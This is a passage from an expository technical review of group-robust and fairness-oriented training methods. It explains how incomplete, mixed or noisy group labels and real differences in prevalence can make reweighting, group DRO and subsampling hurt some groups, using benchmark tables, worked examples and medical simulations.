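The green cross in Schrouff and colleagues' digits was a second shortcut, and balancing the noise colour did not remove it. Real group labels are often incomplete in a similar way. They may record one shortcut but miss another, leave out a whole group, combine examples that follow a shortcut with examples that break it, or be wrong. Reweighting with such labels often still helps on part of the data, but it can push accuracy on another part below that of ordinary training (ERM). The developer may not notice this drop, because measuring it would require the missing labels.

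### Two shortcuts in one picture

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a data set called UrbanCars to test what happens to one shortcut when a method removes another. Each image shows a car on a background, with a second object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (an alley or a forest road, for instance) matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and so does the object (a fire hydrant or a cow). The two match independently, so both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

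The researchers tested several methods with labels for the background, the object or both. When a method had labels for only one shortcut, they also used only those labels to decide when to stop training, as a developer unaware of the other shortcut would. Each result is the average of six runs. The table shows accuracies calculated from the reported accuracy gaps, along with the average accuracy over the four kinds of image. DomainInd is the method with a separate output layer for each group.

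| Labels and method | Both usual | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.2% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% | 74.1% |
| Background: group DRO | 97.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% | 74.5% |
| Background: DomainInd | 96.1% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% | 82.5% |
| Background: subsampling | 94.5% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% | 75.4% |
| Object: group DRO | 97.5% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% | 74.5% |
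| Object: DomainInd | 96.1% | 58.1% | 97.0% | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Object: subsampling | 96.3% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% | 63.9% |
| Both: group DRO | 92.4% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% | 84.1% |
| Both: DomainInd | 89.2% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 88.3% |
| Both: subsampling | 71.4% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

With background labels alone, every method did better than ERM on images with an unusual background and worse on images with an unusual object, where Group DRO's accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 86.4% for ERM. With object labels alone, the pattern reversed.

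This follows from the odds in the training data, where each shortcut alone favours one type of car by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Because the two shortcuts are independent for a given type of car, their odds multiply. When they agree, they favour one answer by 361 to 1, and when they disagree, they cancel out and the network has to rely on the car itself. If the weights make the background uninformative, the object is as informative as before, but the background can no longer cancel it. On an image with an unusual object and a usual background, the odds go from even to 19 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. On an image where both are unusual, the odds against the right answer fall from 361 to 1 to 19 to 1, which is why these images gained in every case.

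By the same reasoning, a model that has stopped using the background should do equally well on images with an unusual object, whatever the background. DomainInd (67.7% and 69.5%) and subsampling (56.2% and 56.8%) fit this closely. Group DRO does not (69.1% and 39.5%), so it was evidently still using the background to some extent.

Li and colleagues named the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Whether partial labels do harm depends on the measure. No method with partial labels did worse than ERM on the worst of the four kinds of image. On average, though, group DRO with one set of labels did no better than ERM, so it had mostly moved errors from one kind of image to another. Subsampling with object labels is the clearest case of harm, because it lost ten points on average and gained only about two on the worst kind of image. It left the network only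 800 of the 8,000 training images, and the network could still use the background as a shortcut. After one pass through the data, ERM's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%, so the background seems to be the easier shortcut to learn.

*MiMu* (2025) provides some evidence that shortcuts compete. In its experiments, a model trained on images with an informative background did worst, and one trained on images with an informative watermark did better. A model trained on images with both performed in between, apparently because it relied less on the background when the watermark was also available.

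Second shortcuts also occur in datasets that weren't designed to contain them. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because the pictures came from carton factories' websites. When they put a similar watermark on all the validation images, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average fall across the models they tested was 10.7 points. Balancing ImageNet by background would not have addressed this shortcut. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), an early study of gender in photographs, found that networks strengthened the association between labels and gender even after training on data in which each label occurred equally often with men and with women.

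### The cost of labelling everything

With labels for both shortcuts, group DRO and DomainInd beat ERM by 10 and 14 points on average, and by far more on the images where both were unusual. Labeling more attributes can therefore help, but each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, and the rarest ones shrink quickly. In UrbanCars, the rarest groups have 10 images each, so subsampling with both sets of labels leaves 80 of the 8,000 images. The resulting model was about equally accurate on all four kinds of image, but its average accuracy was almost six points lower than ERM's.

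In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) formed detailed groups of this kind from face photographs, combining race and age with lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses. The task was to classify gender. ERM's accuracy on the worst group was up to 26 points lower than its overall accuracy, so the groups did reveal weaknesses. Using them for training had mixed results. The table gives worst-group accuracy for two networks on three data sets.

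| Network and data set | ERM | Group DRO | Group-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, UTKFace | 65.9% | 72.7% | 74.2% |
| ResNet-50, FairFace | 71.7% | 71.0% | 74.3% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 91.4% | 89.6% | 92.5% |
| ViT-B/16, UTKFace | 74.2% | 78.6% | 75.0% |
| ViT-B/16, FairFace | 71.4% | 74.2% | 71.4% |
| ViT-B/16, CelebA | 90.6% | 88.6% | 91.1% |

Group DRO did better than ERM in three cases and worse in the other three. None of the three losses is good evidence of harm, because each figure comes from a single training run and the worst groups were probably tiny. The 65.91% on UTKFace, for instance, is what 29 correct answers out of 44 would give, and in a group of that size one image changes accuracy by more than two percentage points. The groups also did not include the gender label, so if some attribute was a shortcut to gender, weighting whole groups could not remove the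 correlation between them.

### A group missing from the objective

The labels can also leave out an entire group of people. The theorem mentioned earlier from *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* shows that this causes a problem for at least one group. If the labels omit that group, group DRO either has no advantage over ERM on the remaining groups or can do worse than ERM on the omitted one.

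The theorem assumes that every member of the population belongs to exactly one group and that each group has a positive share of the population. It also assumes that ERM and group DRO choose from the same set of models, and that this set contains a best model for each objective. The theorem concerns true average losses, not losses on a finite sample.

The proof starts from the earlier observation that any model whose group losses differ from ERM's must have a higher loss than ERM on at least one group.

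Suppose the group DRO solution for the complete list of groups differs from ERM. By the observation, it does worse than ERM on some group. Removing that group from the list cannot raise the lowest achievable maximum loss. If this maximum stays the same, the old solution is still an optimal solution, and it is worse than ERM on the omitted group. If the maximum falls, the new solution's loss on the omitted group must be at least as high as the old solution's, because otherwise the new solution would have a lower maximum loss on the complete list. The new solution is therefore also worse than ERM on the omitted group. If group DRO with the complete list instead gives the same solution as ERM, a similar argument works for omitting the group on which ERM has its lowest loss.

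In a simple example, a model predicts one constant for everybody, and its loss is the squared error. Everyone in the first group has the value 0, everyone in the second has 2, and everyone in the third has 3. The groups' shares of the population are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. ERM predicts the overall mean, 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.6. Group DRO predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest values among the groups on its list.

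| Training | Prediction | Loss, value 0 | Loss, value 2 | Loss, value 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.6 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 1.96 | 1.84 |
| Group DRO, all groups | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.85 |
| Group DRO, without value 3 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| Group DRO, without value 0 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.65 |
| Group DRO, without value 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.85 |

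With the complete list, group DRO lowers the worst loss from 2.56 to 2.25 while barely raising the average loss. If the third group is left off the list, group DRO predicts 1, which equalizes the losses of the two listed groups but raises the third group's loss to 4. That is twice its loss under ERM and higher than any group's loss under ERM. In this example, omitting any one of the three groups gives that group a higher loss than ERM does, though the difference is only 0.09 for the middle group.

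Omitting a group can also be harmless. If the third group had the value 1 instead of 3, ERM would predict 0.8, and group DRO on the other two groups would predict 1, which is exactly the omitted group's value. The effect of the omission depends on whether the best prediction for the omitted group differs from that for the listed groups.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* also includes a simulation in which the needs of the listed and unlisted groups conflict as much as possible. Five features determine the label, and two others are associated with it. In the listed groups, the association is negative for the first of these two and positive for the second, and the signs are reversed in the unlisted group. Across 12 combinations of the number of listed groups and the size of the unlisted one, ERM was always more accurate than group DRO on the unlisted group,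 by 6 to 40 percentage points. With two listed groups and an unlisted group a fifth as large as each of them, accuracy on the unlisted group was 82.3% with ERM and 42.2% with group DRO.

These large differences are weak evidence about robust training itself, because the simulation gave members of the unlisted group zero weight in group DRO, so ERM learned from their data and group DRO did not. In three of the 12 settings, including the one with the 40-point loss, only one group was listed, so group DRO had nothing to balance and was just ordinary training on part of the data. In the theorem, too, groups do not overlap, so an omitted group has no influence on the objective. Few developers would discard everyone whose group they had not identified. More often, an unrecognised group is spread over the recognised ones, as patients with pacemakers are among both men and women. Its weight then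 depends on which recognised groups its members belong to, and reweighting can raise or lower it. This may partly explain why group DRO with a single known attribute still did much better than ERM on CheXpert in the same paper.

### Groups that pull in opposite directions

When groups mix examples that follow a shortcut with examples that break it, it may be impossible to weaken the shortcut by changing the group weights. Zhou and colleagues give a small example with a label Y and a shortcut S, each either 0 or 1. The training data has two groups of equal size.

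| | Group 1, S = 0 | Group 1, S = 1 | Group 2, S = 0 | Group 2, S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with Y = 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

To weaken the link between S = 1 and Y = 1, a method needs more examples with S = 1 and Y = 0, which only the second group has. But in that group every example with S = 0 also has Y = 0, so extra weight on it strengthens the link at the other end. Suppose that half of each group has S = 1, and let q be the weight on the first group and 1 − q the weight on the second. Then:

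P(Y = 1 | S = 1) = q · 1 + (1 − q) · ½ = ½ + q/2
P(Y = 1 | S = 0) = q · ½ + (1 − q) · 0 = q/2

Whatever weights a method uses, an example with S = 1 remains 50 percentage points more likely to have the positive label.

The two mixed CelebA groups described earlier have this structure. Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment on MultiNLI, the sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut to "contradiction". One mixed group combined contradictions containing "nobody" or "nothing" with non-contradictions containing "no" or "never", and another did the reverse. A third group contained all pairs without negation words. Giving more weight to either mixed group therefore trained the model to treat two of the four negation words as signs of contradiction.

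| Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI | Correct groups | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (uses no groups) | 70.8% ± 2.5 | 70.8% ± 2.5 |
| Resampling | 67.0% ± 2.4 | 67.3% ± 1.6 |
| Group DRO | 77.9% ± 1.4 | 69.7% ± 2.0 |

Group DRO lost its whole advantage over ERM when it used the mixed groups. Resampling scored about three and a half points below ERM with the mixed groups, but it did equally badly with the correct groups, so the choice of groups cannot be the reason.

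The researchers also recorded how much weight the examples received during training. With the mixed groups, group DRO concentrated weight on the large group without negation words and gave less to the rare examples that could have corrected the shortcut. Their modified version, which also varies the weights within each group, gave more weight to pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.3%, recovering most of the accuracy lost without correct groups. However, its settings were again chosen using correct validation groups.

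### When a few labels are wrong

A developer may have chosen the right groups but assigned some examples to the wrong ones. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, studied this problem for last-layer retraining, in which a developer retrains only the final layer of an ERM-trained network on balanced data. They show, in theory and in experiments, that errors in the group labels reduce worst-group accuracy whether the developer balances the data by discarding examples from large groups or by giving extra weight to small ones. On several public data sets, their own method, which needs no explicit group labels, outperformed leading methods that use them even when only 5% of the group labels were wrong.

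It may seem surprising that such a low rate matters, particularly as resampling and group DRO tolerated error rates of up to 10% in Alloula and colleagues' experiment. The strength of the shortcut could explain the difference. Let m be the share of examples that break the shortcut and e the share of attribute labels that are wrong, with errors equally likely everywhere. The fraction of the labelled minority that really belongs there is:

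m(1 − e) / [m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e]

If the error rate in the group labels equals the minority's share of the data, exactly half of the examples labelled as minority belong to the majority. In UrbanCars, where a shortcut holds for 95% of the examples, this happens at an error rate of 5%. After equal weighting, the shortcut would still hold for about 75% of the data instead of the intended 50%. In Alloula and colleagues' data, the shortcut held for 87.5% of the examples. With the same error rate, equal weighting would have reduced this to about 63%.

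Random errors in the attribute labels make the weighted data more like the original data. If half the labels were wrong, the labelled groups would have the same make-up, and weighting them would change nothing. Random errors should therefore make mitigation useless before they make it harmful, except that subsampling would still throw data away.

### Inferring the groups

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example. These labels often do not exist. Some methods, such as Just Train Twice, infer them by treating the examples that an ERM model gets wrong as the minority. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* lists others that cluster a network's internal features or assemble a bank of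 candidate concepts.

On UrbanCars, the shortcut that such a method found depended on how long its ERM model had been trained. Li and colleagues tested EIIL, which infers groups from a briefly trained ERM model. Their version then passes those groups to group DRO. After one pass through the training data, the ERM model relied mainly on the background. Inferring groups at that point raised accuracy from 82.3% to 91.3% on images with an unusual background but lowered it from 86.4% to 70.8% on images with an unusual object. After a second pass, the ERM model relied on the two shortcuts about equally. Inferring groups then reversed the effects, and accuracy was 74.0% on images with an unusual background and 88.7% on images with an unusual object. Just Train Twice showed the same reversal.

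The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports two attempts to avoid this problem. Training the first model for 40 to 60 passes, as in the Just Train Twice experiments on Waterbirds, gave results close to ERM's. Another method, extended to use two networks that were each meant to find a different shortcut, did slightly worse than ERM on all three kinds of unusual image.

The researchers' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, worked by using knowledge of the shortcuts themselves. They pasted cars onto unusual backgrounds and put unusual objects next to them. They then trained a separate final layer on each kind of altered image, and another classifier that sets the weight of each layer for a new image. Accuracy was 94.6% with an unusual background, 94.0% with an unusual object and 90.8% with both. The method needs no shortcut labels, but someone has to know what the shortcuts are and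 be able to alter them. On UrbanCars, this also required outlines of the car and the object.

Other methods try to improve a model where it does poorly without defining any groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* introduces MARLA, which starts from a model trained by ERM. MARLA gives each example in held-out data a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for the correct label and γ sets how strongly errors count. It then finds the few directions in the network's internal features along which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and learns a correction to the model's scores using only those directions. The next table compares worst-group accuracies when the researchers had no group labels, even for validation, and chose settings by worst-class accuracy.

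| Data set | ERM | Just Train Twice | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE (heart patients) | 93.3% | 67.2% | 94.2% |
| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 72.1% | 72.1% | 78.2% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 90.1% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 82.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 69.7% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 60.4% | 75.3% |

Just Train Twice was clearly worse than ERM on three of the seven data sets and clearly better only on CheXpert. MARLA was better than ERM on all seven, though on GRACE the difference was smaller than the standard deviation of MARLA's result. MARLA also depended little on group labels for choosing its settings. When all the relevant groups were used to choose them, its accuracy rose from 82.8% to 85.0% on CelebA and from 90.1% to 90.7% on Waterbirds.

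Older methods depended far more on group labels for validation. On GRACE, Automatic Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer with extra weight on high-loss examples, scored 52.7% without these labels and 87.6% with them. Just Train Twice rose from 67.2% to 90.2%. Even with the labels, both scored below ERM. Without them, a developer using either method could have made the model much worse and been unable to measure the damage to the groups that mattered.

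All methods that look for errors can be misled by wrong labels, because a mislabelled example can also have a high loss. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 images follow a shortcut and that a random 10% of the class labels are wrong. Of the 950, 95 have a label that contradicts the shortcut. Of the 50 that don't follow it, 45 have the correct label. A first model that relies on the shortcut would get all 140 of these wrong. About two thirds of them would be mislabelled, so giving them more weight would mostly teach the second model errors.

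Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, point out that the problem is worse when the wrong labels are concentrated in the minority groups. With two classes, a mislabelled minority example appears to follow the shortcut, so its loss is low and an error-based method misses it. They report that an existing method that corrects each label by comparing it with the labels of similar examples loses much of its accuracy in this situation.

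Their alternative, POTER, uses a small validation set with group labels instead of the loss. It builds a reference distribution from this set, giving minority groups most of the weight. It then finds the most efficient way to turn the training data into that reference, moving weight only between examples of the same class. This gives each training example i a number f(i), which is high if more weight on the example would make the two distributions harder to match. POTER then runs ordinary training once, with each example weighted in proportion to exp(−f(i)/τ), where a smaller τ makes the weights more uneven. Jo and colleagues report the best worst-group accuracy to date on standard benchmarks, with and without wrong labels. But the validation set must have correct class labels as well as group labels, and if its groups recorded only the background in UrbanCars, the reference distribution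 would not be designed to correct for the object.

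## When one group really has more cases

Reweighting can also go wrong when the groups are complete and every label is correct. Joint balancing removes even real differences in prevalence, so the resulting model underestimates the risk of a group that really has more cases.

### A simulation with accurate labels

Ionescu and colleagues simulated patients so that they could be sure of every label. Each patient belonged to group A or group B and had three other characteristics. A logistic regression formula added up the effects of all four on the log-odds of having the condition, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the patient's risk. Belonging to group A raised the log-odds by 0.7, lowered them by 0.7 or made no difference, and group A made up either a fifth or half of the patients, which gives six scenarios. In each scenario, the researchers drew 10,000 patients, trained models on 7,000 of them with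 and without joint balancing, and counted errors on the other 3,000. They repeated this 3,000 times.

The weights made almost no difference when both groups had the same prevalence. They did the most harm in the case mentioned in the first section, where group A was the minority and had the higher prevalence, 13.5% against 10%. A logistic regression missed 30.7% of the minority's cases without weights and 36.8% with them, or 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. The majority's miss rate fell from about 41% to 39%. The gap between the groups narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, but 74% of the narrowing came from the rise in the minority's miss rate.

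In a population of 10,000 with these proportions, this means about 16 more missed cases among the 2,000 minority members and about 17 fewer among the 8,000 majority members. The total hardly changes, but a larger share of the missed cases is in the minority group.

Overall accuracy barely moved because the weighted model also raised fewer false alarms in the minority. It classified 154 fewer minority members per 10,000 as cases. This meant about 82 more missed cases but 72 fewer false alarms, so the model made only ten more errors. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, although in medicine a missed case is often much worse than a false alarm.

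The pattern held for five other classifiers, including a random forest and a small neural network. Across all six, the minority's rate of missed cases rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. Without weights, the decision tree's rates for the two groups differed by only 0.3 points. Reweighting raised the minority's rate by 4.5 points and left the majority's about the same, which created a gap of 4.3 points.

*Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* (2023) reports a similar effect in real patients. After reweighting by language, the ratio between the language groups' true positive rates went from 0.91 to 1.35, where 1 means equality, and the ratio between their false positive rates went from 0.84 to 0.29.

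### Why the smaller group moves further

In the condition with the most harm, overall prevalence is 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 10.7%. The joint balancing formula then gives these weights:

| | Share of all patients | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, has the condition | 2.7% | 0.79 |
| Minority, does not | 17.3% | 1.03 |
| Majority, has the condition | 8.0% | 1.07 |
| Majority, does not | 72.0% | 0.99 |

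Weighting multiplies the odds of the condition for every member of a group by the ratio of that group's two weights. For the minority this is 0.793/1.032 = 0.768, and the logarithm of 0.768 is −0.26. With logit(p) short for ln(p/(1 − p)), the general formula is:

shift = logit(overall prevalence) − logit(the group's prevalence)

For the minority:

logit(0.107) − logit(0.135) = −2.12 + 1.86 = −0.26

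For the majority, the shift is −2.12 + 2.20 = +0.08. Kina and Petersen's correction for chest drains makes the same kind of adjustment after training.

The simulated models classified a patient as a case if the predicted risk was at least 50%. After the shift, a minority patient needed a true risk of about 57% to reach that threshold, while a majority patient needed only 48%. Minority patients with a true risk between 50% and 57% therefore lost their positive prediction. Slightly more than half of them should have the condition, which agrees with the 82 in 154 from the simulation.

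The smaller group moves further because the overall prevalence is an average in which the larger group counts for more. If group A's share of the population is α, then:

overall prevalence − A's prevalence = −(1 − α) × (A's prevalence − B's prevalence)

A group's distance from the average therefore depends on the size of the other group. If the two groups differ by 3.5 points, a 20% minority is 2.8 points from the average and the 80% majority only 0.7. The next table shows the four relevant conditions, each described for the group with the higher prevalence.

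| Size of the higher-prevalence group | Its prevalence, and the other group's | Shift in log-odds | Rise in its rate of missed cases | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5%, 10% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5%, 10% | −0.16 | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% | 10%, 7% | −0.18 | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% | 10%, 7% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

The two middle rows have similar shifts but different losses. Ionescu and colleagues explain that the group with 10% prevalence had more of its true cases close to the threshold. In the last row, the minority has the lower prevalence, and its rate of missed cases fell by 11.2 points.

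Even after weighting, the model predicted the condition more often in the higher-prevalence group. The difference in positive predictions fell by about half, from 4.1 percentage points to 2.1. This is because two patients who differ only in their group differ by 0.7 in log-odds, but the prevalences of 13.5% and 10% differ by only 0.34. The weights remove the 0.34 and leave about half of the original effect.

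The formula for the shift is exact only for a correctly specified logistic regression fitted to a large sample with the group as an input. Hospitals often leave race out of their models, and the effect would then depend on features correlated with race. The simulation also used a single threshold. A screening programme might act on a risk of 10%, and most patients who lost their positive prediction at that threshold would not have the condition.

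A developer can equalise prevalence by adding artificial cases to the lower-prevalence group until its prevalence matches the other group's. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves that, with ideal artificial data, this never lowers anyone's predicted risk. Under further conditions, it also narrows the gap in true positive rates. In the simulation above, the equivalent step would raise the majority's predicted log-odds by 0.34 and leave the minority's unchanged. This would cause more false alarms in the majority, because the model would classify its members as cases from a true risk of about 42%.

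### When the records undercount a group

Now suppose that the minority's true prevalence is still 13.5%, but doctors record only half of its cases. The recorded prevalence is 6.75% for the minority, 10% for the majority and 9.35% overall. Joint balancing gives the minority's recorded cases a weight of 1.39 and raises the group's log-odds by 0.35. Both groups then have a prevalence of 9.35% in the weighted data. For the minority, this is closer to the true 13.5% than the recorded 6.75% is, but still well below it.

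Postpartum depression could fit either scenario, depending on what counts as a case. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) used screening questionnaire results as labels for 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital that screens everyone after a live birth. The odds of screening positive were about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high for patients from racial and ethnic minorities as for non-Hispanic White patients. With these labels, joint balancing lowers the predicted risk of minority patients.

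The unweighted models predicted depression 24 percentage points more often for minority patients than for other patients, and missed a smaller share of minority patients' cases. Joint balancing cut the 24-point difference to 2. The true difference in depression rates is hard to work out from these figures, but with an odds ratio of 1.47, two rates can differ by at most ten points. The unweighted models therefore seem to have exaggerated the difference, and the weighted ones may have understated it.

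Diagnoses show a different pattern from questionnaires. *Perinatal depression screening and diagnosis* (2026) found that Black, Hispanic and Asian mothers were more likely than non-Hispanic White mothers to be screened, but significantly less likely to receive a formal diagnosis. If a model learns from diagnoses, depression can appear less common among minority patients, and joint balancing then raises their predicted risk. The questionnaires may undercount cases too. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that low-income urban Black women report milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses.

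Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, faced this problem before a hospital used their model. Their labels came from diagnosis codes and doctors' notes, and they suspected that the recorded rates (9.8% in 2019) reflected how many patients were treated rather than how many were depressed. They therefore calculated the weights in two ways, from the recorded rates and from a published estimate of one in seven. They used neither version and instead removed race from the model, which gave the best combination of performance and fairness on their measures. A single published rate would not have solved the problem, because it does not show which groups' cases are missing.

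### Three kinds of dataset bias

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, put this problem into a more general form for medical images. They distinguish a patient's true condition D, which nobody observes directly, from the recorded label Y. A data set is free of bias in their sense if information about a patient's group does not help to predict the label once the features of the disease are known. A connection between the group and any of three things can break this rule:

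- *Prevalence.* The groups have the condition at different rates, so P(D | group) differs.
- *Presentation.* The same condition looks different in different groups, so P(disease features | D, group) differs.
- *Annotation.* Patients with the same condition receive different labels, so P(Y | D, group) differs.

None of these is unfair in itself. For each kind, the researchers give one example a model should learn from and one it should not.

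| Kind | Legitimate difference | Unfair difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Older people have more Alzheimer's disease | Unequal access to dermatology clinics distorts how common skin disease appears in each racial group |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease |
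| Annotation | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software that extracts labels from X-ray reports works better in one language than another |

Their test is to imagine using the model in an unbiased setting and ask whether the difference would still exist there. If it would, ERM is probably appropriate, and the developer may even want to give the model the patient's group as an input. If it would not, the remedy depends on the kind of bias. Resampling can in theory correct an unfair difference in prevalence. The researchers doubt that there is any general remedy for unfair presentation apart from better data. Unfair annotation may need new labels, because correcting the old ones requires strong assumptions about how the errors arose.

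The data alone may not show which case applies. A recorded prevalence of 6.75% can mean that 6.75% of the group have the condition and doctors record all of them, or that 13.5% have it and doctors record half. In both cases:

P(Y = 1 | group) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, group) × P(D = 1 | group) = 0.0675

This assumes that nobody without the condition has a positive label. Images can also help. If some images seem to show the disease beyond doubt, but only half of those from one group have a positive label, missed diagnoses are a natural explanation. But this assumes that the disease looks the same in both groups. If a harmless condition produces the same appearance more often in that group, the labels could be correct. Even when the kind of bias is clear, no statistic shows whether the difference is legitimate.

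Recent work on auditing labels has not removed this difficulty. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) look for pixels where a model confidently disagrees with a human-drawn outline, and compare how often this happens in each group. They test the method on data with known errors. They also find disparities in a collection of skin images with only one outline each, but say these could have causes other than label errors. Their method for reducing the bias works only if the developer correctly chooses a group with cleaner labels as the reference.

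### When a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier

If the recorded difference between groups is an error, ordinary training can be the worse choice. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove this for an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, under these assumptions:

- The best possible classifier labels the same share of each group positive.
- It is wrong about the same share η of each group, with η below one half, and its errors are spread evenly.
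- The data for group A are accurate. For group B, some positives or negatives are missing at random, some positives have a negative label, or both.
- The amount of training data is unlimited, and the classifier may use a different rule for each group.

The first two assumptions imply that both groups have the same true prevalence, so any difference in the recorded data must be an error. Ionescu and colleagues assume the opposite.

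To see how ERM fails, suppose the best classifier is wrong a third of the time. Of 90 members of group B whom it labels positive, 60 are positive and 30 are negative. If only a third of the positives reach the training data, 20 positives and 30 negatives remain. ERM makes fewer mistakes on these data by labeling all 50 negative. It also labels the rest of group B negative, so it rejects the whole group.

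Blum and Stangl add an equal opportunity constraint, which requires the classifier to find the same share of the recorded positives in both groups. The best classifier still satisfies this on the biased data, because the missing and mislabelled positives are a random selection. Rejecting all of group B would now mean rejecting all of group A as well, which causes many errors if group A is large. The best classifier beats this option when:

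(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population, β₊ and β₋ are the shares of its positives and negatives that stay in the data, and ν is the share of the remaining positives that are mislabeled. A second, similar condition rules out calling everyone positive. If both conditions hold, training with the constraint recovers the best classifier exactly. In the example, they hold whenever group B is less than three quarters of the population. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, they hold for any amount of bias the model allows.

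Reweighting also works, but in fewer situations. Blum and Stangl's version gives extra weight to group B's recorded positives until positives are as common in group B as in group A. It adjusts only group B, whereas joint balancing adjusts both groups. They prove that this recovers the best classifier when group B's positives are either missing or mislabeled, but not always when group B's data have both missing examples and wrong labels.

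Reweighting fails in the following case, adapted from theirs. Group B has 100 qualified people and 300 unqualified ones, and the features separate them perfectly. The data contain all 100 qualified people, but 60 of them have a negative label, and only 60 of the unqualified people are present. A quarter of these 160 records are positive, as in group A, so the weights change nothing. Because most of the qualified people have a negative label, ERM rejects all the qualified people in group B. The equal opportunity constraint still recovers the right classifier if group B is less than about five sixths of the population.

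| Method | Missing positives | Mislabelled positives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting group B | Recovers | Recovers | Can fail |
| Equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) | Recovers under the conditions | Recovers under the conditions | Recovers under the conditions |
| Equalized odds (equal false positive rates too) | Recovers under the conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Demographic parity (equal shares of positive predictions) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

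*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result on equal opportunity to arbitrary data distributions and types of classifier. The result still requires the most accurate classifier to be fair on the true data, and also robust. The fairness requirement is not met in the simulation by Ionescu and colleagues. The unweighted logistic regression has the same form as the formula that generated the data, so it is close to the best possible model. But it misses 31% of one group's cases and 41% of the other's, so an equal opportunity constraint would exclude it.

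### Removing group information from the model

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones and colleagues use the same three kinds of bias to work out when fair representation learning can help. Methods of this kind, such as CFair, remove group information from a network's internal features. They call such a method effective if it removes group information that ERM would have used, and harmless if it loses no information that helps to predict the label in the test data. A well-trained ERM model uses group information only if it helps to predict the label in the training data. A method can therefore be effective only if the training data is biased, and harmless only if the test data is unbiased, so no method can be both when the training and test data have the same distribution.

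To see what happens when the distributions differ, the researchers introduced one kind of bias at a time into training sets of X-rays, skin images and eye scans. They blurred half of one group's positive images, deleted half of them or labelled half of them negative. They tested all the models on the unaltered data, which they treated as unbiased. In 660 training runs, removing group information improved on ERM only when the bias was in presentation (the blurred images) and the group was easy to recognise from an image. Removing it gave little benefit for the other two kinds of bias. When the group was hard to recognise, it made accuracy substantially worse for both groups.

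This is surprising because *No Fair Lunch* described such methods as promising when groups differ in prevalence, but doubtful when they differ in presentation. However, blur is a simple change, so the result may not apply to a disease that develops differently in different groups.

### What a gap between groups means

People often try mitigation because error rates differ between groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will usually have such differences, however much data it learns from. They use causal graphs to work out which differences to expect when groups differ in their features, in their risk given the same features, in prevalence, or in how the condition looks. The best model need not perform equally well on every group in any of these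 cases. Its true and false positive rates must be equal across groups only if the groups differ in prevalence alone and the model does not use group membership.

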